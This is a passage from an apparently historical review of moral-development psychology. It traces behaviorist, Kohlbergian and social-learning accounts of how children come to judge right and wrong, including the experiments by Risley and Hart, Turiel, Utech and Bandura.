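But Skinner recognized that countercontrol often fails. He named five groups who are mistreated because they can't resist effectively: the very young, the old, prisoners, and people with psychosis or intellectual disabilities. The safeguard is therefore weakest for small children, whom his moral training was meant for. He thought outsiders would have to protect them. His preference for positive reinforcement makes that protection more important, because he believed people seldom resist control by reward. A girl whose parents praise her for agreeing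 with them may never feel that she has anything to resist.

### Experiments with children

Other psychologists applied Skinner's principles to child development. Sidney Bijou and Donald Baer published the first volume of *Child Development* in 1961. They defined development as progressive change in the interactions between a child's behavior and her environment, and Baer later argued that age itself explains nothing. On this view, if seven-year-olds judge a boy by how many cups he breaks and nine-year-olds judge him by his intentions, a behavior analyst should find out what children experience between those ages. Arranging the same experiences earlier should produce the change earlier.

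Baer's experiments also suggested that children could learn good conduct without a reward for each good act, by forming a general habit of imitation that occasional praise could maintain. In 1964, he and James Sherman had a talking puppet praise preschool children for copying its nods, mouth movements and nonsense phrases. Some of the children also began to copy its lever pressing, although it never praised them for this. When the puppet stopped praising the other kinds of copying, they copied the lever pressing less as well.

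Jacob Gewirtz and Karen Stingle argued in 1968 that generalized imitation could replace the Yale group's idea of identification. A girl who has often earned approval by copying her mother will copy her in new ways too, including how she treats other people. But she might just as easily copy her mother's lies, so in this theory her moral development depends on how her parents behave and which kinds of copying they approve of.

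Todd Risley and Betty Hart came closer to studying honesty in *Developing Correspondence Between the Non-Verbal and Verbal Behavior of Preschool Children* (1968). At the end of each day, they gave children a snack for saying that they had played with a certain material, such as blocks. While they rewarded any such claim, true or false, the children's play hardly changed. Then they gave snacks only for true claims. In one group of six, all the children began to play with the material, while in another group of six, the children at first made fewer false claims instead. In both groups, the children's claims came to match their play more closely. After several rounds with different materials, Risley and Hart could change what the first group played with just by rewarding what the children said about it.

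The fullest later statement of the approach is a chapter by Gewirtz and Martha Peláez-Nogueras, *Proximal Mechanisms Underlying the Acquisition of Moral Behavior Patterns* (1991). They combined direct reinforcement, imitation and rule-following, and treated what children do and what they say about right and wrong as separate kinds of behavior, each with its own learning history. This would explain why Hartshorne and May found only a weak connection between children's moral knowledge and their honesty, since parents often praise a child for saying that cheating is wrong without knowing whether she cheats. When a child's words and conduct do agree, it would be because somebody has reinforced the agreement, as Risley and Hart did.

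Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras also studied how babies learn to use their mothers' expressions as signals. Mothers made an arbitrary gesture, such as putting a fist to the nose, before the baby could reach for a hidden object. One gesture meant that reaching would have a pleasant result, and another meant an unpleasant one. Babies younger than a year learned to look at their mothers and to reach or hold back accordingly. Children could learn to respond to a frown or a "no" in the same way, although this experiment concerned the baby's own comfort, not right and wrong.

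Direct evidence about morality remained scarce. Skinner himself mostly studied rats and pigeons. Behavior analysts did show that teachers' attention could increase cooperative play and sharing, and by the late 1960s many schools and institutions were using their methods. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, a program at the National Training School for Boys, a correctional institution, particularly excited Skinner. The boys worked toward educational goals under a token economy, earning tokens they could exchange for things they wanted. Even if their schoolwork improved, that would not show whether they became more honest.

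Risley and Hart's experiment is more relevant, but it also leaves out the hardest part of honesty. The teachers had watched the children play, so they knew which claims were true. Children who tell the truth to someone who already knows it might still lie to someone who doesn't, such as the man who asks the girl about the broken fire engine, who was out of the room when the wheel came off. Skinner's principle of stimulus control gives a reason to expect this.

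## Kohlberg's stages and the case against learning theory, 1958–1983

Skinner regarded a child's reasons as another behavior that a psychologist would have to explain by her past. Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) thought those reasons were the best evidence of her moral development. He had planned to become a clinical psychologist, but as a graduate student at the University of Chicago he read Piaget and began interviewing children about moral problems.

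For his doctoral dissertation, *The Development of Modes of Moral Thinking and Choice*, Kohlberg (1958) studied boys aged 10, 13 and 16. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, says there were 72 boys, from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago.

### The druggist and the dying woman

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a form of radium that might save her. The radium costs him $200, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the price. The druggist won't lower it or let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have stolen the drug, and why. He also asked whether the theft violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give.

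Kohlberg scored boys on how they defended their answers, regardless of whether they approved of the theft, and the interviewer asked further questions to draw out their reasoning. A child could do well on Hartshorne and May's tests of moral knowledge by guessing what adults wanted to hear, but it is harder to guess a reason one doesn't understand.

An interviewer could use the same questioning on the girl who leaves the fire engine alone. "It's his, and he asked me not to" sounds like respect for another person. But if asked why it matters that the engine is his, she might say that you get in trouble for touching other people's things.

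### Six ways to justify a theft

Kohlberg sorted the boys' reasons into six moral stages, each an organized way of justifying moral judgments. He believed that people reach the stages in a fixed order. The table shows how someone at each stage could defend Heinz. Most of the defenses follow answers that Crain quotes, but those for Stages 4 and 6 follow Crain's descriptions of those stages.

| Stage | What makes an act right | Why Heinz should steal the drug |
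|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | Obeying powerful people and staying out of trouble | He asked first and isn't taking anything big, so he won't get punished |
| 2. Exchange | Meeting one's own needs and making fair deals | His wife might return the favor someday |
| 3. Good relationships | Having good motives and doing what people close to one expect | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die |
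| 4. Social order | Doing one's duty and upholding law and authority | His religion teaches that life is sacred |
| 5. Social contract and rights | Protecting basic rights and keeping laws that people have freely agreed on | Her right to live comes before property, and a stranger's would too |
| 6. Universal principles | Following principles that anyone could accept from anyone's position | Even the druggist would agree if he didn't know whether he would turn out to be the sick woman |

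Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the middle two conventional and the last two postconventional. People at the postconventional level can judge their own society's rules by a standard that doesn't depend on those rules.

People at the same stage can disagree about Heinz. One boy at Stage 2 said that Heinz might steal the drug if he wanted his wife to live, but didn't have to if he would rather marry someone younger and better-looking. People at different stages can also use the same words. A child at Stage 1 and an adult at Stage 4 may both say that stealing is against the law. The child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult can explain what would happen to society if everyone broke the law for a good cause.

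Kohlberg also listed the motives for obeying rules at each stage. In order, they are avoiding punishment, gaining rewards, avoiding other people's disapproval, avoiding official censure and guilt, keeping the respect of an impartial observer, and avoiding self-condemnation. A behaviorist could read most of this as a list of reinforcers and punishers, in roughly the order a child might learn to respond to them. But motives were only one aspect of a stage. Kohlberg also scored others, such as what boys thought made a human life valuable.

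*The Child as a Moral Philosopher* (Kohlberg, 1968) describes how a boy called Tommy changed his thinking about the value of human life. At ten, Tommy said it was better to save many unimportant people than one important person, because a whole bunch of people have more furniture. Kohlberg scored this at Stage 1. At 13, discussing whether a doctor should end the life of a woman in great pain, Tommy said that her husband wouldn't want it, and that you can get a new wife but it isn't really the same. Kohlberg scored this at Stage 2. At 16, Tommy said that a family can become attached to a dog, but not as they can to a human being, and Kohlberg scored this at Stage 3. The first answer is plainly different from the others, but the second and third are close enough that another reader might have put them at the same stage, so it matters a lot how reliably people can score such answers.

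### Honesty and upbringing

Kohlberg used the stages, and other researchers' findings about honesty and child-rearing, to argue that conditioning could not explain moral development. His arguments in *Moral Development* are separate from one another, and some are much better than others.

One argument against learning theory is that children do not become clearly more honest between the preschool years and adolescence. If parents build a conscience by rewarding honesty and punishing deceit, a twelve-year-old might be expected to cheat less than a four-year-old, after many more years of rewards and punishments.

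Few learning theorists had to accept that prediction. The Yale group thought conscience forms in early childhood, so they had no reason to expect conscience to keep growing. Skinner could have said that honesty depends on what happens to children who cheat, and that adults may not catch older children any more often than younger ones. The finding suggests that resistance to temptation is a poor measure of a child's moral development, and Kohlberg was right to look for a better one, but reinforcement could still explain the honesty. The finding is also a problem for Kohlberg, because it means children's moral reasoning improves for years without making them noticeably more honest.

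Kohlberg's argument from upbringing is more damaging to learning theory. Investigators had looked for ways of raising children that produce a strong conscience. The methods that correlated with resistance to temptation in one situation usually did not correlate with it in another. Those that correlated with guilt, as measured by stories and doll play about misdeeds, did not correlate with good conduct. Withdrawal of love, which Sears and his colleagues had expected to be especially effective, was unrelated to self-critical guilt.

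Kohlberg also cited research on children in Israeli kibbutzim. These children saw their parents in the evenings and on holidays, but were taught how to behave mostly by nurses, teachers and other children. Investigators found few clear differences in moral judgment, guilt or everyday conduct between them and children from city families.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a conscience has to come from identifying with one's parents, but much weaker evidence against conditioning, since a nurse can praise and scold as well as a mother can. Some of the weak correlations may also come from poor measurement of parents' discipline and children's honesty.

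Kohlberg thought upbringing mattered. He suggested that children advance through the stages faster in warm families that let them share in decisions, give them responsibility and point out how their acts affect other people. He thought these practices work by giving children opportunities for role taking, his term for seeing things from someone else's position. A learning theorist could agree that the practices work but explain why differently.

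Kohlberg acknowledged that punishment had striking effects in experiments such as Aronfreed's. He concluded that reinforcement theories might explain how children learn to conform in the short run, but not how they develop morally. The claim about short-run conformity has good experimental support. The claim about moral development relies partly on studies that failed to find long-term effects of upbringing, so it depends on how good their measures were.

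### Concern with punishment in children who are seldom punished

Kohlberg found that children whose parents seldom punish them think no less about punishment than other children do. Even young children whose parents said they never used physical punishment might use it heavily when acting out misdeeds with dolls. If children's ideas about right and wrong came from their own rewards and punishments, those who were seldom punished should think about punishment less.

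This way of thinking can be so strong that most of the four-year-olds in Kohlberg's study with Krebs and Brener called a boy bad because he was spanked, even though he had obediently watched his baby brother.

These findings refute a simple theory in which a child's concern with punishment depends on how much of it she has received, but they do not rule out that she needs some experience of it. Kohlberg himself thought that permissively reared children learn about punishment from people outside the family, and a theorist who allows for learning by observation could give nearly the same explanation.

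The seven-year-olds in the same study are harder to explain, because most of them called the boy good despite the spanking. A learning theorist might say that by seven they had often heard adults praise children for looking after a baby, and that this praise outweighed one spanking in a story. If so, they should go back to judging by the punishment when they have never heard anyone praise the good deed. The story of the baby brother can't test this, because looking after a baby is a familiar good deed.

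### The same order in Taiwan and Turkey

Kohlberg's most important argument was that children everywhere go through the stages in the same order. He and his colleagues interviewed boys and young men aged 10 to 21 in Taiwan, Yucatán, Turkey and the United States, including some from tribal or village communities. In every group the stages appeared in order from 1 to 4, and Stage 1 became less common with age.

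Cultures teach different moral beliefs, and Kohlberg thought this was compatible with his theory. In Crain's example, one culture discourages fighting and another encourages it. A young child in the first culture may say that fighting is wrong because you get punished for it, and a young child in the second may say that it is all right because you don't get punished. Years later, the first child may say that constant fighting would lead to anarchy, and the second may say that society would break down if people didn't defend their honor. They still disagree about fighting, but both have moved from Stage 1 reasons to Stage 4 reasons.

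Kohlberg thought that direct teaching could not explain the sequence of stages, because parents and teachers would have to teach each new way of thinking at the right point. He thought children work out the stages when they argue with others and find their own reasons inadequate, and he denied that the stages simply unfold as the body matures. Intelligence helps, but many bright children are not morally advanced. Middle-class children moved faster and further than working-class children, and popular children were ahead of unpopular ones. Kohlberg attributed this to their having more opportunities for role taking.

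A fixed order of stages is weaker evidence against reinforcement than it seems. Children everywhere learn to add before they learn to multiply because multiplication is hard to understand without addition, but we can't tell from this order whether praise helped them learn either. Kohlberg explained the order of his stages similarly. He thought a person has to understand an exchange between two people before she can understand what members of a group may legitimately expect of each other, and has to understand that before she can think about general principles of justice. If he was right, even children who learned entirely by reinforcement would have to learn these ideas in this order.

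The argument works much better against the idea that children absorb their elders' moral views. Most American adults do not reason at Stage 1, so children who simply copied them would not either. It is hard to believe that anyone taught Tommy to value people by their furniture, or praised him for doing so. A behaviorist could say that he had generalized from hearing adults talk about expensive things, but the theory would not have led anyone to predict his answer.

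There was also some evidence that young people recognize better reasoning before they can produce it. James Rest, who worked with Kohlberg, presented adolescents with arguments from different stages. They understood arguments below their own stage but disliked them, and they preferred the highest-stage arguments they heard, even when they did not fully understand them. But past approval could explain why they liked an argument they had often heard from adults they respected. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to control which arguments children heard, as Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel did in a 1966 training study.

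### Following the boys for twenty years

At first, Kohlberg's evidence for the order of the stages came mostly from comparing boys of different ages. Such comparisons cannot show that any particular boy went through the stages in turn, because a sixteen-year-old at Stage 3 might never have been at Stage 1. Kohlberg therefore went back to the same boys every three or four years.

In Kohlberg's own follow-up, published in 1969, and in Holstein's, published in 1973, most of the young people either stayed at the same stage or moved up by one. But some appeared to have skipped a stage, and others had gone backward. These first results troubled Kohlberg. He decided that his scoring was at fault because it gave too much weight to what people said about a topic and not enough to how they reasoned about it.

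Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues wrote a new scoring manual using interviews with seven boys from the original sample. They tested the predicted order of stages on 51 others, each of whom Kohlberg's group had interviewed again at least twice over the twenty years. Crain reports that in their 1983 results, nobody skipped a stage and about 6 percent of the 51 showed signs of going backward. Four other longitudinal studies had similar results, although in two of them as many as 15 percent went backward.

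Revising a scoring system because it gave unwelcome results invites suspicion. Colby and her colleagues sensibly wrote the manual using one set of boys and tested it on another, but they knew what pattern the theory required. The new manual also made the higher stages harder to reach, so fewer boys could be recorded as falling back from them. Still, the revision did not guarantee that boys would go through the remaining stages in order, and the results are good evidence that these boys usually did. Some of the few reversals may have been scoring errors.

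The boys were also more consistent in their reasoning than Hartshorne and May's children had been in their honesty. Across nine dilemmas, they answered at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. However, this may be partly because the dilemmas were all conversations about what people should do, while Hartshorne and May's tests involved tasks as different as an arithmetic test and a box of coins.

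The new scoring made moral development look much slower. Stage 4 had been the most common stage by age 16 under the old system, but under the new one it became the most common only when the men were in their twenties and thirties. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of the same data, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, while Stage 3 rises and then falls.

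### The missing highest stages

Stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties and remained rare, and Stage 6 disappeared from the scoring manual. In 1968, Kohlberg had given Richard as an example of Stage 6. At 24, Richard said that a human life has inherent value whether or not any particular person values it. By 1983, no answer could be scored as Stage 6. Kohlberg kept the stage as a theoretical endpoint and explained that his dilemmas did not distinguish it well from Stage 5. That may be true, but it left him without evidence that people reach Stage 6.

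He had also reported in 1968 that some middle-class young people in every country he studied reached Stages 5 and 6, mainly between the ages of 16 and 21. That claim relied on the old scoring, and the later results make it very doubtful. In isolated villages and tribal communities, investigators rarely found adults beyond Stage 3. Critics such as Elizabeth Simpson argued that Kohlberg had taken his ideal of moral reasoning from Western philosophy and then measured everyone else by it.

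According to *The Moral Development of the Child*, John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies in 27 countries concluded that Kohlberg's stages up to about Stage 4 could be regarded as universal. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, are generally sympathetic to Kohlberg but accept that people in other cultures sometimes reason from genuine ethical principles that his scoring manual does not cover.

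Kohlberg argued that village life offers little to challenge Stage 3. Concern for other people's feelings works well when everyone knows everyone else, but someone who moves to a city has to deal with strangers and sees the point of impersonal laws. But on this explanation, where development stops depends largely on a person's surroundings. A behaviorist could agree that city life teaches people to value laws, and would add that it does this by changing what happens to them when they rely on goodwill.

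### What the interview measures

William Kurtines and Esther Greif reviewed the research in 1974, while scorers were still using the old system. They objected that investigators did not give or score the interview in a standard way, and that the scores were of little use for predicting what people do.

The first objection was fair at the time. In the original system, scorers assigned each statement to a stage, so the result often depended on a boy's choice of words. They also gave each whole answer a single score, which was difficult when the answer contained conflicting statements. The later manual required three standard dilemmas and specified two issues to examine in each, such as life and punishment in the story of Heinz. Its developers reported that different scorers agreed well and that people received similar scores when they retook the interview.

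Even with the manual, a child who understands a principle but can't put it into words may get a low score in the interview. Rest's alternative, the Defining Issues Test, asks people to rate ready-made considerations. They tend to appear more advanced on it, because recognizing a good reason is easier than thinking of one. A person's stage therefore depends partly on how the investigator asks. Some of the rise in stage with age may also come from learning to speak well about morality, which adults praise.

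Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, made a different objection in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. Kohlberg had derived his stages from interviews with boys and men. She argued that the stages treat impartial justice as the height of morality and undervalue care for particular people, which she thought was more central to women's moral thinking. As a result, women often scored at Stage 3 while men scored at Stage 4 or 5.

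Rest replied that Gilligan had exaggerated the sex difference in scores, and later reviews supported him. Snarey and Samuelson report that the standard scoring shows no significant bias against women, and that women do slightly better than men on Rest's test. Girls and women tend to mention care somewhat more often, though both sexes reason about both care and justice. Gilligan was more successful in arguing that Kohlberg's dilemmas and manual do not represent care adequately. This limits what his stages cover, but it gives little support to reinforcement theories. Like Kohlberg, she thought moral understanding develops, and she tried to trace its development in interviews with women who were deciding whether to have an abortion.

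### Judgment and conduct

Kurtines and Greif's complaint about prediction was harder to answer, because Kohlberg had himself criticized tests of moral knowledge as poor predictors of whether children cheat. He replied that mature reasoning affects conduct only when a person sees what the principle requires. A young child may not think of cheating as a breach of trust, so her stage should make little difference to whether she cheats. Stage seemed to matter more among college students. In one experiment, 11 percent of those who reasoned from principles cheated, compared with half of those at the conventional level.

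Kohlberg also cited an experiment in which a researcher told participants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. Of those who reasoned from principles, 75 percent refused, compared with 13 percent of the others. In Stanley Milgram's well-known version, the shocks were fake but the participants did not know it. Snarey and Samuelson describe an analysis of 26 students from Milgram's research that separated those who relied on their own moral judgment from those who relied on external authority, a difference that can occur at any stage. Of the independent students, 86 percent stopped giving shocks, whatever their stage, and none of those who relied on authority did. The groups were small, but independence may have mattered more than stage.

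In 1980 Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies and concluded that moral reasoning and conduct are related overall. He thought the strength of the relationship must depend on other things, such as how much a person cares about acting consistently with her judgments. The results for cheating and delinquency were in the expected direction but uneven. Berkeley students who joined the Free Speech Movement in 1964 reasoned more from principles than similar students who didn't, but investigators found no such difference in some other protests.

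A correlation between moral reasoning and conduct doesn't show that the reasoning came first. A girl who has learned to share because her friends reward it may later develop good reasons for sharing. If two girls have equally good reasons but behave differently, the explanation must also consider their situation and what they have learned to expect in it. Kohlberg's findings don't explain such differences, so the explanation has to come from other theories, including theories of reinforcement.

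Kohlberg came to accept part of this when he began working in schools. He had dismissed the teaching of particular virtues as a "bag of virtues" approach, but in 1978 he wrote that an educator has to deal with behavior as well as reasoning, and "must be a socializer." He and his colleagues set up a democratic group in a high school. Its members at first treated a theft as the victim's bad luck, but after a year they regarded stealing as a failure of trust that concerned everyone. Kohlberg saw this as the group's move from Stage 2 to Stage 3, though Skinner could have said that its members had begun to reinforce honesty in one another.

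## Experiments that tried to change children's moral judgments, 1963–1974

Kohlberg's follow-up of the Chicago boys showed the order in which their reasoning changed, but not what caused the changes. Other psychologists ran experiments that tried to change children's judgments. If a child judges as she does because of what adults have praised or shown her, an adult should be able to push her judgments in either direction. But it should be hard to push her back to a way of reasoning she has outgrown if she has worked out a better one.

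In 1963, Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald reported the first influential attempt to change children's moral judgments in *Influence of Social Reinforcement and the Behavior of Models in Shaping Children's Moral Judgments*. They accepted that children generally pay more attention to intentions as they get older, but doubted that this shift followed a fixed developmental sequence.

### An adult who disagrees

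For *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments*, Utech (1971) read children twelve pairs of stories like Piaget's about the broken cups. From the answers, Utech picked 36 children who mostly judged by damage and 48 who mostly judged by intention.

An experimenter then read more stories to each child. For some children, a woman, whom psychologists call a model, answered every other story, always in the way the child usually didn't. In one group the experimenter praised only the model's answers, and in another he also praised the child for agreeing with her. A third group had no model, and the experimenter praised children when they gave their less usual kind of answer. Immediately afterward, a different experimenter took each child to another room and read new stories without the model.

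The children who had heard the model shifted significantly toward her way of judging and kept to it in the other room. They shifted about as much whether or not the experimenter had praised them for it. The children who had received only praise did not change significantly.

These results cast doubt on Piaget's view that children come to judge by intention rather than damage through long experience with other children. Children began judging by intention after listening to just one adult. Those who already judged by intention also went back to judging by damage about as readily as the others made the opposite change.

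The results were also awkward for operant theory, because praising the children added nothing to the model's influence. But praise alone had fewer chances to work than a model did. At the start, the children gave the less usual kind of answer only about one time in five. Over a dozen stories, the experimenter would have had two or three chances to praise a child who had no model, while a child with a model heard an example at every other story.

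An operant theorist could also explain why the model influenced children who received no praise during the experiment. A child who has spent years earning approval by agreeing with adults might agree with the model too, much as children copied the puppet's lever pressing without praise. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that adults must reward each moral judgment separately, but not against every theory in which imitation depends on past rewards.

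### Repeating the experiment

In 1969 Philip Cowan and three colleagues, Langer, Heavenrich and Nathanson, repeated Bandura and McDonald's experiment and criticized it. They objected that Bandura and McDonald had made Piaget's theory too rigid by treating it as two separate stages that divide at about age seven, whereas Piaget had expected children to change at different ages. Many of the children in the original experiment already gave both kinds of answer, so perhaps the model had only made them give one kind more often. Bandura and McDonald had also tested the children immediately afterward, and had counted which character the children called naughtier without considering their reasons.

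Cowan and his colleagues therefore included children who judged very consistently by damage or by intention, and some in between. They tested some children immediately and others two weeks later, and scored their reasons as well as their choices. They got nearly the same results. Bandura replied that the model had influenced the children in both directions, at both times of testing and by both ways of scoring.

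Cowan and his colleagues thought their data still showed that children moved more easily toward judging by intention than away from it, as Piaget would have predicted. Bandura answered that they had only looked at a graph and had not tested the difference statistically.

David Utech, a doctoral student at Loyola University Chicago, tested whether a model could change the moral judgments of 100 children aged six to ten. Half had judged by intention in an average of 1.8 out of ten stories, and the other half in 8.5. He exposed 80 of the children to a model who took the opposite view, while a comparison group of 20 heard the same stories without her. About three weeks later, he read new stories to all of them. The model had influenced both groups, but she had moved the children who judged by damage further. Both groups had started with about the same room to change, so that alone did not explain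 the difference.

In the original experiment, the experimenter had always praised the model, so the children might have changed their judgments because they saw what earned praise. Utech also tested this possibility by praising the model in front of some children and staying neutral in front of others. His approval never increased the model's influence.

Other children could be just as persuasive. LeFurgy and Woloshin played children recorded answers, telling them the voices were their peers', and some children went from judging by intention back to judging by damage. Piaget had expected contact with peers to move children the other way. He could have replied that hearing peers disagree on a recording is very different from having to settle an argument with them over a game of marbles.

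Some investigators had more success with rewards than Bandura and McDonald. Doornink (1972), in *A test of the effects of reinforcement and cognitive conflict*, reviews several of these experiments, including one in which Jensen and Larm changed children's judgments with material rewards. Reinforcement could evidently change what children said about such stories under some conditions, so Bandura and McDonald's negative result is not conclusive.

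### What one child's answers can show

It was harder to tell whether any of these children's understanding had changed. Suppose the girl from the playroom, now seven, takes part in one of these experiments. At first she says John is naughtier than Henry because he broke fifteen cups. She then hears the model call the child with the worse intention naughtier in story after story.

Later, an experimenter tells her about a boy who drops ten plates while helping to clear the table, and another who chips one plate by throwing it at his sister. The girl says the second boy is naughtier. She may have learned to consider what the boys were trying to do, or she may have learned a backward rule, that in these stories whoever breaks less is naughtier. Her answer doesn't show which, because the worse intention always goes with the smaller damage. A child who has learned the backward rule could therefore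 look as mature as one who understands intentions.

A different pair of stories would show which of the two the girl has learned. Suppose both boys are helping to clear the table, and one drops ten plates while the other drops one. She should say that neither is naughtier if she has learned to judge by intention, but blame the boy who broke one plate if she has learned the backward rule.

The experimenter could also ask for her reasons, but an answer such as "He threw it, and the other boy was only helping" might not show that she understood. According to Dworkin, who analyzed the procedure in 1968, Bandura and McDonald's model gave reasons along with her choices, so a child could have copied those too. It would be more informative to ask the girl about something the model never discussed, such as whether John would have been naughtier if he had known about the tray, or what she would say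 to a boy who promised to feed a friend's rabbit and forgot.

The same kind of questioning could help explain why a child seems to have gone backward. For example, a nine-year-old who used to blame Henry might blame John after listening to a model. If she still thinks John would have been much worse had he smashed the cups on purpose, she can still consider intentions, and may have decided that the adults in this room use "naughty" to mean "destructive."

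Elliot Turiel, Kohlberg's former student, objected in 1969 that the children in these experiments had gone along with the model to gain approval. Several results count against the simplest version of this objection. Bandura and McDonald changed both the experimenter and the room before the final test, and other investigators found that the changes lasted for weeks. Utech's model worked just as well without his approval. But Utech ran every session himself, so his children may have remembered what he seemed to want, even though he never said so. When he explained the experiment to them afterward, nearly all of them were sure the model had not influenced them.

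Glassco, Milgram and Youniss tested in 1970 whether reinforcement had changed more than a habit of answering. They retested children whose judgments had shifted under reinforcement in an earlier study by Crowley. Some heard moral and nonmoral stories mixed together, while others heard all the moral stories first. A child who had only picked up a habit should find it easier to maintain when similar stories followed one another. The children who heard the mixed stories gave more of the new answers. Doornink reports that the investigators took this as a change in moral judgment itself. The result suggests that the children had learned which features of a story to attend to, though they could do that without understanding why intentions matter.

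More recent research gives another reason to be careful with the word "naughtier." Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues found in *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (2013) that children's judgments of accidental harm develop differently from their judgments of failed attempts to do harm. They argue that children come to use two processes, judging how wrong an act was by the person's state of mind and assigning punishment by the outcome, and that the first process limits the second. A child who calls John naughtier might therefore mean that he did something worse or only that he should get a bigger punishment. Cushman and colleagues regard the shift toward intention as a reorganization of children's moral concepts, which is closer to Piaget's view than to Bandura's, though such a reorganization could still depend on what adults say and do.

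### One stage up, two up and one down

Turiel had already tried a different method in *An Experimental Test of the Sequentiality of Developmental Stages in the Child's Moral Judgments* (1966), which used Kohlberg's dilemmas. He found each boy's main stage, then had the boys take the part of someone facing a dilemma and hear conflicting advice. Some heard reasoning one stage below their own, some one stage above and some two stages above. Turiel later interviewed them again to see how their reasoning had changed.

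Kohlberg's theory predicted that reasoning from one stage above a boy's own would influence him most, because he could follow it well enough to see that it handled problems his own reasoning did not. He would find reasoning from the stage below inadequate because he had already moved past it, and reasoning from two stages above too hard to use. If boys simply absorbed what they heard, the three kinds of advice should have had similar effects.

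The advice from one stage above did produce the most change. The experiment tested the stage theory better than the experiments with broken cups had, because it compared the influence of different kinds of reasoning rather than only showing that children could be persuaded. But the final interview included dilemmas from the first one, and Doornink points out that the boys may have learned something to say about those dilemmas without being able to apply the reasoning to new ones.

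Familiarity may also explain part of the result more simply. People reason at more than one stage, so a boy at Stage 3 probably uses some Stage 4 reasoning already. He has also often heard it from adults, who commonly appeal to law and duty, whereas Stage 5 reasoning is rare. He might therefore pick up the Stage 4 advice more easily. This explanation works less well for a boy at Stage 2, who has often heard adults reason at both of the stages above his own. Comparing boys who started at different stages would help to show how much familiarity matters.

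Charles Keasey's 1971 experiment was more troublesome for Turiel. Keasey gave some participants an opinion opposed to their own, with no reasons. Others heard the opposing opinion with reasons from their own stage or one stage above. He tested moral reasoning on new dilemmas, which avoided the problem with Turiel's interviews. All three groups improved more than a comparison group, and the level of the reasoning they had heard made no clear difference.

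Keasey's result weakens the claim that people advance mainly by hearing arguments from the next stage. It is also hard to explain as copying, because the first group heard no reasons to copy. Learning that someone disagreed may have been enough to make them think harder about the problem. Kohlberg could accept this, since people might discover on their own that their reasoning is inadequate.

### Reinforcement as information

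Bandura concluded that learning theory had misunderstood both imitation and reward. In the usual operant account of imitation, a child sees an act, copies it and receives a reinforcer. Bandura objected in *Social Learning Theory* (1971) that children often learn from someone without doing anything at the time. A girl may watch her brother apologize, receive no reward herself, and apologize in the same way a week later when he is not there. She learned how to apologize before she first did it, so a reward for apologizing cannot explain the learning.

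Bandura distinguished between learning an act and performing it. In an experiment he published in 1965, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than the others. But when he offered the children treats for showing him what the adult had done, the groups did about equally well. Seeing the punishment had affected what the children chose to do much more than what they had learned.

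Bandura argued that reinforcement influences people mainly by giving them information and incentives. A girl can learn from her mother's smile which of the things she has just done was welcome, and the smile gives her a reason to do it again. If she already expects a reward, she may also watch a model more closely and rehearse what she sees. The expected reward then affects learning before it arrives, whereas in Thorndike's law of effect a reward strengthens an act that has already happened.

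Part of the evidence came from experiments in which adults talked or made up sentences while an experimenter approved of certain kinds of words and ignored the rest. Spielberger and De Nike found that people did not use more of the approved words until they had noticed what earned the approval. But they checked whether people had noticed only once every 25 trials. Kennedy checked every five or ten trials and found that people began to use slightly more of the approved words before they could say why. Other experimenters rewarded muscle movements too small for people to detect, and the movements became more frequent. Bandura accepted, based on these results, that reinforcement can strengthen simple responses automatically.

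He doubted that it could teach a complicated rule in the same way. He imagined a task in which people hear a word and have to answer with a number. To get the number, they must subtract the number of letters in the word from 97, divide the result by 3 and multiply by 5:

R = ((97 − N) / 3) × 5

For "lamp," a four-letter word, the answer is 155. Someone guessing at random would almost never say 155, so there would be almost nothing to reward, while someone who has heard the rule can answer correctly at once. Although moral rules are not arithmetic, the example suggests why praise had so little effect on children who seldom gave the answer that would be praised.

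Bandura thought people could also work out rules from examples. In one kind of experiment, a model made up passive sentences from a list of nouns, and children later made up passive sentences of their own from different nouns. He interpreted the moral judgment experiments in the same way, as showing that a child who listens to the model forms an idea of how the model judges and can apply it to a story the model has never heard.

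By 1989, Bandura was writing in *Social cognitive theory* that consequences influence people "largely by creating beliefs" about what their actions will lead to. He also held that people judge themselves by their own standards, and that their satisfaction or disappointment with themselves can guide them when no one else is there. He wrote that explaining behavior only by external rewards and punishments gives a "truncated image of human nature."

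He still rejected Piaget and Kohlberg's view that children's thinking changes from one uniform kind to another. He preferred to explain development by many separate skills, which children learn largely from other people. If so, a child who judges by damage may need someone to draw her attention to intentions and explain why they count. Utech's results partly fit this account. Children who had judged by damage moved toward intention more readily when his model explained her answers. But children who had judged by intention did not move toward damage any more readily when she explained that rule, although she explained it just as clearly. If children learn whatever rule a model explains to them, the explanations should have helped in both directions.

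## Why reinforcement accounts lost favor, 1958–1980

Bandura kept reinforcement in his theory but gave it a smaller role. Meanwhile, other psychologists were questioning reinforcement in general. Kohlberg's arguments were about moral judgment, but much of the evidence for these wider objections came from rats, pigs and monkeys, so applying them to a child's conscience requires care.

### Is the law of effect circular?

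If a reinforcer is whatever makes an act more frequent, the claim that reinforcers make acts more frequent seems true by definition. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, called Skinner's version of the law of effect a tautology for this reason. He thought the definition suited experiments on how best to reward rats for pressing a bar, but he objected to its use in ordinary life. In his book on language, Skinner had written that readers can reinforce a writer across centuries and that people can find it reinforcing to describe pleasant things that haven't happened. Chomsky concluded that "reinforcement" had become a cover term for wanting, liking and wishing that hid the differences among them.

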